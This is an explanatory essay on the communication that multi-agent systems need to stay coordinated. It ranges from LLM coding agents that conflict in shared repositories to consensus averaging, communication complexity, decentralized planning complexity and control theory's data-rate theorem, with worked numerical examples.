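# How much communication AI agents need to stay coordinated

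## Agents, channels and the kinds of coordination

In computer science and control engineering, an agent is a program or machine that observes part of a situation, acts on it and can exchange messages with others. Examples include warehouse robots, drones in formation and programs that run on large language models. When several agents share a task, each sees only part of it, but their actions still have to fit together. Agents usually coordinate by sending messages, but messages take time and use up capacity, some never arrive, and an intruder may alter others. How much a team needs to communicate, how often, and between which members depends on the kind of coordination the task demands and on how bad the channel is.

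Suppose two coding agents are working in the same software repository. One developer has asked agent A to make a list sort ignore case, and another, unaware of this, has asked agent B to let users sort in descending order. Both changes affect the same line of code, so each agent can write a version that works by itself but conflicts with the other when someone merges them. This example comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 155 such pairs of requests. Some pairs are contradictory, meaning the obvious solutions conflict in the same code though a joint solution exists. Others are complementary, meaning two pieces of new code must share an interface. On the contradictory pairs, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests 62% of the time. Two agents working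 in parallel, unaware of each other, did so 16% of the time, and the best of four messaging arrangements raised that to 32%.

Those agents had a fast, reliable link. If each message instead took ten minutes to arrive and one in five were lost, the harm to their coordination would depend on what they were trying to do.

### Three demands on communication

Sometimes the agents only have to reach one joint decision from scattered information. For example, A knows one sorting requirement, B knows the other, and a single design (one sort call with a case rule and an optional reversal) satisfies both. Nothing changes while they talk, so they only need to exchange a fixed total amount of information, however slowly, and can then stop communicating. A ten-minute delay makes them late, and they have to resend a lost message, but they can still agree on the design.

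Keeping up with a changing situation is harder. If a dozen other developers keep committing changes while A and B work, some of what A learned about the code an hour ago is now false. The agents must keep receiving information at a sufficient rate for as long as the work lasts, and a message that arrives late may be useless. Control theory gives the exact minimum rate for some physical systems. Dahleh and Rinehart report in *Networked Decision Systems* (2011) that the lowest bit rate that can stabilise a linear system depends only on its unstable modes, the patterns of motion in which errors grow unless corrected.

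Some joint actions work only if every agent takes part. Say A and B each maintain one of two services, and both services must switch to a new data format at noon. If one switches alone, both break. A must be sure that B has received the message "switch at noon", B must be sure that A is sure, and so on without end. Theorists call this condition common knowledge. On a link that can lose any message, extra capacity does not provide that certainty.

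### Coordination without messages

Agents can sometimes work without communicating. If someone has split the repository in advance, confining A to one set of files and B to another, neither needs to hear from the other until the merge. The precision of the split matters. In *CooperBench*, a benchmark of 652 paired coding tasks, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents that avoided conflicts named more files and line numbers than agents that collided. Those agents negotiated the split themselves, but a planner can also impose one beforehand. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) studies assignments that give each agent a separate code scope and examines whether language-model agents respect them.

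Agents can conflict even when they follow their plan. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of agents' changes and found that in 47.3% of the textual merge conflicts, the two agents had written to entirely different files. The sample was stratified, so this share may not hold for repositories in general. Assigning agents different files doesn't rule out conflicts because Git compares whole branches, including changes that a branch has picked up from elsewhere. A fixed plan also depends on communication, since somebody has to know both requirements before the work begins. That communication happens earlier, when the channel is presumably better, but the plan becomes outdated if the situation changes.

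A convention is like a plan that covers a whole class of situations instead of one. Drivers who keep to the right, for example, do not have to negotiate with each oncoming car. In a repository, a house rule on names and data formats might settle much of what agents would otherwise have to discuss. Mediratta and colleagues found that in 53% of failures on complementary tasks, the two halves merged cleanly but did not work together because they differed on a name, a function signature or the shape of the data. They did not test whether a written rule would have prevented this, though it seems easy to try.

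Agents can also observe what others have done to the environment they share. In the same benchmark, this was the most efficient remedy. When B started only after A had finished, and could see A's code but received no messages, joint success on contradictory tasks rose from 16% to 54%, with almost no change in the number of tokens used (the units of text that a language model processes). Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, the average rose from 19% to 60%, matching a single agent that had both requests. However, B has to wait for A to finish, and the last agent in a queue of a hundred has to wait for the other ninety-nine.

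Oddly, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when B could also read the history of A's edits. The transcripts suggest that B often mistook edits under A's name for faulty attempts at B's own task and replaced them.

### What a channel does to messages

Even in the silent hand-off, information flows between A and B through a channel, the repository. A channel is any path that a message takes from one agent to another. Its capacity is the most bits per second it can carry with an arbitrarily low error rate. Its delay is the time between sending and arrival, and its loss rate is the share of messages that never arrive. If a channel is open to tampering, someone can alter or forge messages on it. False messages can also come from a Byzantine agent, a team member that may send anything, including different lies to different receivers.

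These properties trade off against one another. In information theory, coding data in long blocks makes transmission nearly error-free, but the receiver has to wait for each block. Dahleh and Rinehart point out that in control systems, feedback can correct moderate errors, while delay does serious damage. Capacity alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a link will work for agents that must track something as it changes.

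Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, apply this vocabulary to language models that supervise control systems. The time a model takes to compute an answer acts as delay, and a failed call to the model acts as a lost message. Because the model outputs discrete tokens, its numbers arrive rounded. They treat hallucination, a plausible but wrong answer, as a disturbance whose size has a probabilistic limit, rather than as loss, because an answer did arrive. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem. It depends on the assumed limit, which is harder to justify for a model that is occasionally wrong by a wide margin.

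### The averaging rule

The communication graph, or topology, has agents as its nodes and links that show who can send messages to whom. Consensus means that all agents hold the same value, or values within a stated tolerance of one another. Stability means that errors or disagreements stay bounded or die out.

The simplest rule that leads to consensus has each agent move part of the way towards its neighbours. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the formal study of such problems back to work in the 1960s on how panels of experts come to agree. In each round, agent *i* replaces its value *x_i* with

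*x_i* + ε × (sum of *x_j* − *x_i* over all neighbours *j*),

where ε is the step size. Put three agents in a line, so that the middle one hears both others and the outer ones hear only the middle. They start at 0, 6 and 12, with ε = 0.25.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Distance of outer agents from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 6 | 9.375 | 3.375 |

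Agent 1 moves by a quarter of 6, and agent 3 moves by the same amount in the other direction. Agent 2 stays where it is because the pulls from its two neighbours cancel. The sum stays at 18, because whatever one agent gains a neighbour loses, so the agents converge on the average, 6. Each round multiplies the disagreement by 0.75, and after fifteen rounds the outer agents are within 0.1 of the middle.

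The factor comes from the graph. The Laplacian is a matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever a link joins two agents. For the line it is

```
 1  -1   0
-1   2  -1
 0  -1   1
```

One round of the rule multiplies the list of values by *I* − ε*L*. Here *L* is the Laplacian, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. An eigenvector of *L* is a pattern of values that *L* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The pattern (1, 1, 1), full agreement, has eigenvalue 0, so the rule does not change it. The pattern (−1, 0, 1) has eigenvalue 1, and (−1, 2, −1) has eigenvalue 3. The starting disagreement in the example, (−6, 0, 6), is six times the pattern with eigenvalue 1, so each round multiplies it by 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

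That second-smallest eigenvalue is called the algebraic connectivity, λ2, and the contraction factor in the example is 1 − ελ2. A larger λ2 means faster agreement. Linking the two outer agents to each other raises λ2 from 1 to 3 and lowers the factor to 0.25.

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in a technical-report version of the same article, prove that the rule reaches consensus on any connected two-way graph if ε is below 1/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of links that any agent has. Here Δ is 2, so the limit is 0.5. They give the general speed as 1 − ελ2, which needs a small correction because agents can overshoot one another when ε is close to the limit. The safe figure is the largest absolute value of 1 − ελ over all the nonzero eigenvalues. The rule becomes unstable when ε is far past the limit. With ε = 1 and starting values of 4, 10 and 4, the values become 10, −2 and 10 after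 one round, and −2, 22 and −2 after two.

### When the messages are text

Language-model agents do not follow this rule. Their messages are sentences, and the same prompt can produce different replies. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) notes that fixed averaging weights also leave out the influence an agent gains from the length or persuasive wording of its messages.

Part of the theory still holds. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash debate topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. In every round each agent read its neighbours' latest statements and wrote a new one, and a separate model scored the text from "against" to "for". The spread of opinion decayed exponentially, and the number of rounds it took to halve closely matched the prediction from the graph. The λ2 in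 their formula corresponds to the 0.75 above. It is an eigenvalue of the averaging weights, not of the Laplacian, so a smaller value means faster agreement. The prompts told agents how much weight to give their own opinion. Without those numbers the final spread roughly doubled, so some of the fit may come from the instructions.

In a debate, agents only have to respond to what they have just read. In coding work, they can receive messages without reading or acting on them. Mediratta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 agents never read about a third of the messages that reached them, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Those agents had to remember to check an inbox, but messages also went unused when Khatua and colleagues inserted each one directly into the recipient's next prompt. They reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to cases where one agent had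 clearly stated what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it were not. Their models date from 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among them), so the share may have fallen since. Measures of channel capacity or message loss would not detect this failure, because the messages were delivered.

### Agreement and being right

The averaging rule takes no account of which answer is correct. The three agents in the line will settle on 6 even if the correct answer is 12. If agent 3 keeps its value fixed at 12, the others will converge to 12, but they would converge to a wrong value in the same way. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment, where any common value will do, from computing a particular function of the starting values, such as their average.

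Language-model agents often reach agreement, but not at the average of their starting opinions. In the debates of Yazici and colleagues, the averaging model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against 32% of the time, no better than chance. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions, with groups tending to drift against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the drift one exchange at a time. Over 73,080 exchanges, he recorded how the probability that a model assigned to a claim changed after it saw a peer's view, using eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Some models moved away from the peer's view, which averaging cannot reproduce with any weight. In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured updates, populations of four of the eight models became confident of false claims,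 and λ2 explained almost none of the variation in where they ended. The title is too strong, since the debates on Gemini show that topology can still determine how fast views change, and models this small are weak evidence about the ones that now write software. The mechanism is still worrying because it is so simple. If each round adds 0.01 to a population's average confidence in a claim, a group that starts at 0.3 is certain after 70 rounds, whether or not the claim is true, and more messages only get it there sooner.

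## What messages must contain for a joint decision

The agents in those debates had no private evidence, so talking could only change how they weighed what they all knew. When evidence is split between agents, as with A and B and their separate sorting requirements, they have to share some of it. Communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, is the study of the fewest bits that parties must exchange to compute a result that depends on what each of them holds.

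That number can be far smaller than the amount of evidence. B needs only the requirement about case, not A's whole conversation with the developer. A message is sufficient for a decision if an ideal reader could decide as well from the message as from everything the sender knows.

### Asking before answering

Suppose agent A has a maintenance manual that marks each of K error codes "service" or "no service". Agent B sees which code a broken machine is showing and has to decide whether to service it.

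If only A may send, and A doesn't know the code, its message must let B recover any entry. With K = 1,024 there are 2^1,024 possible manuals. A 1,023-bit message can take only half that many values, so A must send the same message for at least two different manuals. Those two manuals differ in some entry, and if B needs that entry, B will be wrong for one of them. A must therefore send all 1,024 bits to guarantee that B is correct. If a small chance of error is acceptable, A can send fewer bits, but the number still grows in proportion to K.

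If B can ask first, it sends the position of its code, which takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits, and A replies with one bit. The exchange therefore takes 11 bits instead of 1,024.

Asking saves bits but takes longer, because the answer can't be sent until the question arrives. On a link with a ten-minute delay, B waits twenty minutes instead of ten. The saving also disappears if B has many machines to look after and the manual never changes. By the 94th lookup, the questions and answers have used 1,034 bits, more than the whole manual.

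Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave this problem to language-model agents. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B (9 and 27 billion parameters), and a smaller one, Gemma-4-E4B, as a check. A delivery budget limited the messages in each case to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens, and each model call had a separate allowance of 4,096 tokens for reasoning. They generated 50 manuals with 16 entries each and 50 with 64. The agents chose which entries to send, and a program copied the values into short records such as "E017=1" so that the agents could not miscopy them.

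With a 64-token limit, a fixed rule that sent entries in order had room for seven, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The model that read them answered 74 of 100 correctly, partly by guessing. When B asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. When A also knew the code from the start, the two methods tied at 100, which confirms that the advantage of asking first came from A not knowing the question.

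It also came from a clumsy format. Chu and Shen tried sending the table as a string of hexadecimal digits, each of which can hold four yes/no entries. In this format, a complete 64-entry table and B's code took 28 to 33 tokens. One-shot sending produced correct answers in all 50 sampled cases, as did asking first.

For a manual of 1,024 entries, sending the whole table took 233 to 251 tokens, while the question and answer took 28. The ratio was about 9 to 1 rather than the theoretical 93 to 1, presumably because fixed wording makes up most of a short message. Asking also required three model calls instead of one, which raised inference from about 5,095 tokens per case to 42,604. That may be worthwhile over a radio link with little bandwidth, but it seems a poor choice for two programs in the same data centre.

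An agent also has to ask for the information. The Gemma agent that held the code failed to send it in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first scored 35 of 50, slightly below the 37 for one-shot sending. In the 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader, the reader always answered correctly. Qwen3.5-9B only occasionally failed to send the code, but the reader then answered anyway, and in 17 of the 18 errors that followed, it gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

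### What probability reports lose

Agents that share only their conclusions, such as how likely each thinks it is that an order is correct, can leave out the facts they need for a joint decision. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If the ordered and delivered types are independent and both types are equally likely, each agent's honest estimate of a match is 50%, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates reveals nothing, but exchanging the connector types, at one bit each, would show whether they match.

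Chu and Shen call the damage the reporting loss. Let Y be the outcome, S the information all agents share, U their private evidence and P the exact probabilities they derive from it. The reporting loss is

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H, the conditional entropy, measures the uncertainty about Y that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. For the connectors, the first term is one bit (0.693 nats, the unit Chu and Shen use) and the second is zero. The reports lose everything. Better calibration cannot help, because the definition already assumes that each agent's probability is exactly right.

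Sometimes agents can combine their probabilities and lose nothing compared with pooling all their readings. Suppose a machine has an even chance of being faulty, and a shared inspection that is correct 75% of the time indicates a fault. Three agents each have a private sensor that is correct 70% of the time, and the sensors err independently. Two sensors indicate a fault and one does not. The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each agent combines it with its own sensor, which gives odds of 7 to 1 for two of them and 9 to 7 for the third. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 63 to 1, but that counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra copies and leaves 7 to 1, or 87.5%, exactly what someone with all the readings would calculate. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives 77%.

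This correction also worked for language models. In 32 patterns of sensor readings, the corrected formula recovered the exact joint answer from the probabilities that both Qwen models reported.

The harder version of the connector task added capacity and temperature limits. The corrected formula got 44 of 60 cases right (73%) with each of the three models, while passing the underlying specifications to a reader got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the message format. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the formula, because the task's rules make 46 of the 64 possible combinations (72%) incompatible.

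Chu and Shen tested whether the reporting loss predicts the size of the penalty by building nine versions of a task in which the loss ranged from zero to 0.693 nats. With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every version. With Qwen3.5-9B, it followed the prediction much less closely because the smaller model made mistakes of its own, including 19 invalid answers out of 288 when it had all the facts.

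Coding agents often face the same problem as the connector agents. Two agents can each be confident that their half of an interface is sound, yet have chosen different names for the same function. They would discover the mismatch if they sent each other the names, but not if they sent only confidence scores.

### Whether the receiver can use the message

Sufficiency is defined for an ideal reader, so a model can receive a sufficient message and still answer incorrectly. When Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B the complete 1,024-entry table, it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when they reran the same prompts with the reasoning allowance raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The receiver's extra computation fixed the errors, and extra channel capacity could not have done so because the message was already complete.

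In these artificial tasks, the probabilities are known exactly, each fact has a label, and the agents know the rules used to draw the cases. In a real repository, an agent may not realise that a fact matters to anyone else, and nobody can calculate the ideal answer for comparison. The tests of the largest table used only 25 manuals. The experiments are good evidence of what a message format can carry, but weaker evidence of how often working teams fail in these ways.

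Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, come closer to ordinary agent work. In their set-up a sender with a broad view of a task writes a short message, normally at most 128 tokens, to a receiver that must take the next step. They split a message's value into two parts:

value = gain − protocol tax.

The gain is how much the message would reduce the error of the best possible receiver with the same limits. The tax is how much the message widens the gap between the actual receiver's error and that of the best one, for instance because irrelevant wording distracts the actual receiver. The tax can be negative if the message is easy to use.

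A sufficient message, which preserves everything relevant to the decision, can still be nearly useless to a limited receiver. For any degree of compression, it is provably possible to construct a task and a limited receiver that makes no errors with the full context but errs close to half the time with the compressed message. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are.

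A test that held the target fixed suggests that milder versions are fairly common. When Xie and colleagues put the same content in a different surface form, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and by 6 points on ContextBench, which tests whether agents find the right code. Accuracy did not change on BFCL, which tests function calls.

The same messaging arrangement can help on one task and hurt on another. On ContextBench, a Qwen3.5-9B receiver chose both the right file and the right type of action 63.3% of the time alone and 77.5% of the time with messages from a larger Qwen model. On ToolSandbox, which tests the use of software tools, messages from the same sender lowered the receiver's accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%, a drop of 17 steps in a small sample of 72. The receiver scored 91.7% when a 9-billion-parameter model wrote the messages instead,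 so the drop came from a poor match between the larger model's messages and this receiver.

Xie and colleagues also gave identical messages to eight different receivers on ContextBench. Most scored between 69% and 73%. GLM-5 identified the right file 74% of the time, as often as any of them, but chose the right action in only about 55% of those cases. MiniMax-M2.5 chose the right action in only 5% of the cases where it identified the right file. These models often chose to read a file when the benchmark expected an edit. Reading before editing is reasonable, so the scoring may explain some of this, but the results show that a receiver can recognise the correct content in a message without taking the intended action.

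### Larger teams

In larger teams, each agent has more messages to combine. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. The agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or share files, and each had to submit the answer for the whole data set. The simplest tasks only require aggregation, such as finding a maximum. Others depend mainly on exchanges between neighbours, and the hardest, such as sorting all the data, can require information from every agent. The study tested three open-weight models in 1,620 experiments in total.

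DeepSeek-V3.1 performed best, with an average success rate of 36.9%. Its success rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. On the hardest tasks, it was zero with 50 or more agents.

Larger teams also had more data to process, which makes a task harder even for one agent. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a single agent all the data that each team had held between them. For GPT-OSS-120B the success rates were:

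| Team size | Aggregation: single agent | Aggregation: team | Hardest tasks: single agent | Hardest tasks: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Part of the decline comes from the growing amount of data, and the rest comes from splitting that data among agents. Splitting it between even two agents halves success on the hardest tasks.

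Liu and colleagues' logs only partly support their conclusion that agents gather enough information but fail to put it together. The most common failure, in 37.2% of the runs they classified, was submitting an answer too early. In one run, an agent contacted only 28 of its 100 teammates, too few to work out the answer, and submitted 208 instead of 114. In 28.6% of runs, an agent had received all the data, according to the logs, but still miscalculated, in one case answering 619 instead of 620. In 29.9%, the agents failed to agree. One team of 100 produced twelve different answers to the same checksum. A run could fall into more than one category.

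Early submission seems the easiest of these to prevent, since a program can count how many teammates have reported before it accepts an answer. Liu and colleagues tested only open models from 2025, so stronger models may do better at the arithmetic.

### Planning for silence

A team that finds messages hard to use well could try to settle everything in advance. The plan would have to give each agent an action for every sequence of observations it might make, and these actions would have to fit whatever the other agents might have seen. The number of possible plans grows quickly. If two agents each choose between two actions five times, with one yes/no observation between choices, each agent can face 31 different histories and so has 2^31, or about two billion, possible plans. Together the two agents have about 4.6 × 10^18 possible joint plans.

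Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method avoids this growth in general. Their model has a set of states, agents that each receive their own observations, and a reward that depends on what all the agents do. They ask whether any joint plan earns at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps, fewer than the number of states. For two or more agents this problem is NEXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Most theorists expect the worst cases to take more than exponential time.

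The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random on a huge board and reveals one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its square without hearing from the other. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be identical, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire board. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024, the tiling covers 1,048,576 squares. If the agents could talk, each could send its square's position in 20 bits, and they would only need a rule for picking two tiles that fit.

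In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) add messages to the model and work out how much easier planning becomes. They assume messages arrive instantly and without error, and they vary the penalty for sending them.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
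| Their combined observations reveal the full state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even combined, they see only part of it | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, while PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory but probably much more time. Free messages make planning easier because every agent can send everything it observes. No other policy does better, since an agent with all the observations can still do whatever it would have done with fewer. The team can therefore plan as if it were a single agent with all the sensors. When messages have a cost, planning is no easier in the worst case, because the cost may be so high that nobody sends anything.

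These results concern optimal plans for the hardest instances. A team that accepts a good but suboptimal plan, or whose task has a convenient structure, may need far less. Even a polynomial-time method can be impractical when a task has very many states.

### When a message is worth its cost

Planning is easier when communication takes no time or attention, but real messages take both. For example, two robots pushing a box may have to spend time communicating that they could have spent pushing (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, a shorter version of the complexity paper).

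Sending an agent extra information can make it less accurate. When Xie and colleagues gave a Qwen3.5-9B receiver the sender's entire context instead of a short message on ContextBench, its accuracy fell to 29.4%, less than half of what it achieved with no message. The argument for sending everything also assumes that extra information never makes an agent worse, which is true for an ideal reader that can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

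An agent therefore needs some way to decide whether to send. Pynadath and Tambe examine a rule from an earlier system called STEAM, for the moment when one agent learns that the team has reached its goal. The agent announces this if

*p* × *C*(miscoordination) > *C*(message),

where *p* is the probability that teammates would otherwise fail to notice. Suppose agent A has fixed a bug that B is also working on. If there is a 20% chance that B would waste an hour on it, silence costs twelve minutes on average, and a message that takes B one minute to read is worth sending. If B would almost certainly notice the fix anyway, say with a 1% chance of missing it, the expected waste is 36 seconds and A should stay silent.

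The rule takes little computation to apply, but it treats the probability and the cost as fixed numbers. Pynadath and Tambe found that it makes agents send too many messages in a significant range of settings. Their exact test for the same decision compares the team's expected future reward with and without the announcement. This requires a sum over every possible sequence of states and observations. With ten states, ten joint observations and five steps, the sum has 100^5, or ten billion, terms.

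Xie and colleagues instead estimate the value of a message from earlier records of when messages helped. On 300 ContextBench steps, never sending gave 65.0% accuracy at 1,300 tokens per step, and always sending gave 78.7% at 3,235. Their selector, which chose between no message, a short message and the full context at each step, reached 73.7% at 1,735 tokens. It used about 50 extra tokens per step for each percentage point gained over never sending, and going from the selector to always sending took about 300 per point.

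## How many bits, and how often, a changing situation demands

Xie and colleagues' selector evaluates one message at a time. In a changing situation, several decisions not to send can each seem sensible but together leave the receiver badly out of date. A simple example shows where control theory's minimum rate comes from.

### The data-rate theorem

Suppose a cart has to balance a pole. Agent A is a camera that sees how far the pole leans, and agent B drives the cart but cannot see the pole. Without correction, the lean grows by a factor *a* each time step. With *a* = 1.5, a lean of 2 mm becomes 3 mm and then 4.5 mm. B knows only that the true lean lies within some interval, say 16 mm wide.

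The pole's motion stretches this interval by a factor of |*a*| in each step, because two leans that differ by 1 mm now will differ by |*a*| mm afterwards. Driving the cart does not undo the stretching, since it shifts both ends of the interval by the same amount. Only a message from A can narrow it. With R bits, A can distinguish 2^R cases, so it can divide the interval into 2^R equal parts and tell B which part contains the lean. After one step,

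new width = old width × |*a*| / 2^R.

The interval shrinks only if 2^R is larger than |*a*|, that is, if

R > log2 |*a*|.

Unequal parts would not help. If one part is narrower than average, another is wider, and the lean may fall in the wider one. This condition is the data-rate theorem for a single quantity. With one bit per step, the width in millimetres develops like this:

| Step | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 |
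|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 16 | 54 |

For *a* = 1.5, the minimum is an average of log2 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits per step. If A sends three bits every five steps (0.6 per step), the interval grows by a factor of 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 and A divides it by 8, so B just keeps up. One bit every two steps (0.5 per step) is too little, because the interval grows by a factor of 2.25 and A only halves it. For *a* = 2, the minimum is exactly one bit per step, and at that rate B's interval never becomes smaller than it was at the start.

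Most machines have several quantities that affect one another. The eigenvalues of the system's equations then replace *a*, and each gives the growth factor of one pattern of motion. The minimum rate is the sum of log2 |λ| over all eigenvalues λ whose absolute value is above 1. If one pattern grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, another doubles, and a third shrinks to 0.8 of its size, the minimum is 0.585 + 1 = 1.585 bits per step. The third pattern adds nothing because its errors shrink without correction.

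*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. It credits more general versions for systems without noise to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) describes the minimum as the rate at which the system itself generates uncertainty, a rate the channel has to match.

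A nonlinear system may have no single set of eigenvalues that holds everywhere, so Kawan and Yüksel count command sequences instead. With *n* bits, a controller can tell at most 2^*n* situations apart and so can choose among at most 2^*n* sequences of commands. If keeping the system within bounds for an hour takes a million different sequences to cover the possible starting states and disturbances, the controller needs about 20 bits in that hour. The faster the set of possible states expands, the more sequences the controller needs.

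### Noise and the exact number of messages

Draughts and bumps also disturb a real pole. Suppose each step adds a disturbance of at most *d* to the lean. A can still manage with one bit per step if *a* is below 2, by reporting only whether the pole leans left or right. If B knows that the lean is at most *C* in either direction, the sign halves the interval, the motion stretches it, and the disturbance adds to it:

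new *C* = (*a*/2) × *C* + *d*.

Repeating this brings *C* down to *d* / (1 − *a*/2). With *a* = 1.5 and disturbances of up to 1 mm, B can eventually guarantee a lean of no more than 4 mm. At *a* = 2 the formula gives no finite limit, because each bit cancels only the stretching, so the disturbances add up.

This argument comes from *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018), which also settles the harder case in which disturbances have no upper limit. The paper shows that A needs at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number, and that this many are enough. That is two messages (one bit) for *a* = 1.5 and three messages (1.585 bits) for *a* = 2. The number of bits is above log2 *a* because A must choose from the same number of messages at every step. Nair and Evans had already shown that an average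 of log2 *a* bits is enough if the number of messages may vary.

The simple left-or-right scheme fails when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, because sooner or later a gust pushes the pole outside the interval B expects, and the error then grows without B noticing. Kostina and colleagues solve this by having B interpret each bit according to a schedule. For a fixed number of steps, each bit means left or right. The next bit reports whether the lean is still inside the expected interval. If it isn't, B stops correcting, and A tests larger and larger intervals, one bit at a time, until one of them contains the lean. The normal routine then restarts from that interval.

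The guarantee applies to an average size of the error over all possible disturbances (formally, one of its moments), so the error can still occasionally get very large. In the equations, B waits while A searches, but a real pole would probably fall over before A finished.

### What the minimum rate does not buy

At the minimum number of bits, errors stay bounded, but the bound can be too wide to be useful. With *a* = 1.9 and disturbances of up to 1 mm, one bit per step is enough for stability, but B can only guarantee that the lean stays within 20 mm. A second bit lets A divide the interval into four, which reduces that limit to 1.9 mm. Further bits help little, because the latest disturbance can always add as much as 1 mm that no earlier message could have reported.

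Recovery is also slow with one bit per step. Even without disturbances, B's uncertainty shrinks by a factor of only 0.95 per step, so reducing it to a tenth takes 45 steps. With two bits per step, the factor is 0.475 and the same reduction takes four steps.

The price of speed has its own formula. If an error grows in proportion to e^(*At*) without correction, and the designer wants it to shrink in proportion to e^(−σ*t*), the controller must receive at least

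(*A* + σ) / ln 2 bits per second,

as Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, show. With *A* = 1, stability alone takes 1.44 bits per second. Halving the error every 1.4 seconds (σ = 0.5) raises this to 2.16. Tallapragada and Cortés (2014), in *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates*, prove a version for several quantities by comparing the volume of the states that B considers possible with the volume that the target allows. In their result, the extra cost of speed counts once for every quantity that wouldn't shrink that fast on its own, so a system with ten of them pays ten times.

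All these minimums assume that A and B know exactly how the pole behaves. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2018) calculates the minimum when A and B know only a range for *a*. If *a* lies between 2.65 and 3.35, the minimum is 1.88 bits per step, which includes extra bits to make up for bad predictions. If A and B knew that *a* was 3.35, the worst value in the range, they would need only 1.74 bits per step.

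If the range extends 1 or more on either side of its middle value, no data rate is enough. Even if B learns the present lean exactly, its prediction of the next lean can be wrong by as much as the present lean itself, so the error may not shrink. Okano and Ishii consider controllers that don't narrow down *a* from experience, and one that does could presumably do better.

### Consensus with one bit

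The three agents in a line that averaged their values of 0, 6 and 12 had a much easier problem than the one with the cart. Their values change only when the agents change them, so *a* = 1, log2 1 = 0, and there is no minimum rate above zero. However, the agents exchanged exact numbers in every round, which no digital channel can carry.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2011) prove in *Distributed Consensus With Limited Communication Data Rate* that agents on any connected two-way graph can reach the exact average of their values with one bit per link per round, however many agents there are. Each agent sends a correction to its neighbours' existing estimate of its value instead of the value itself.

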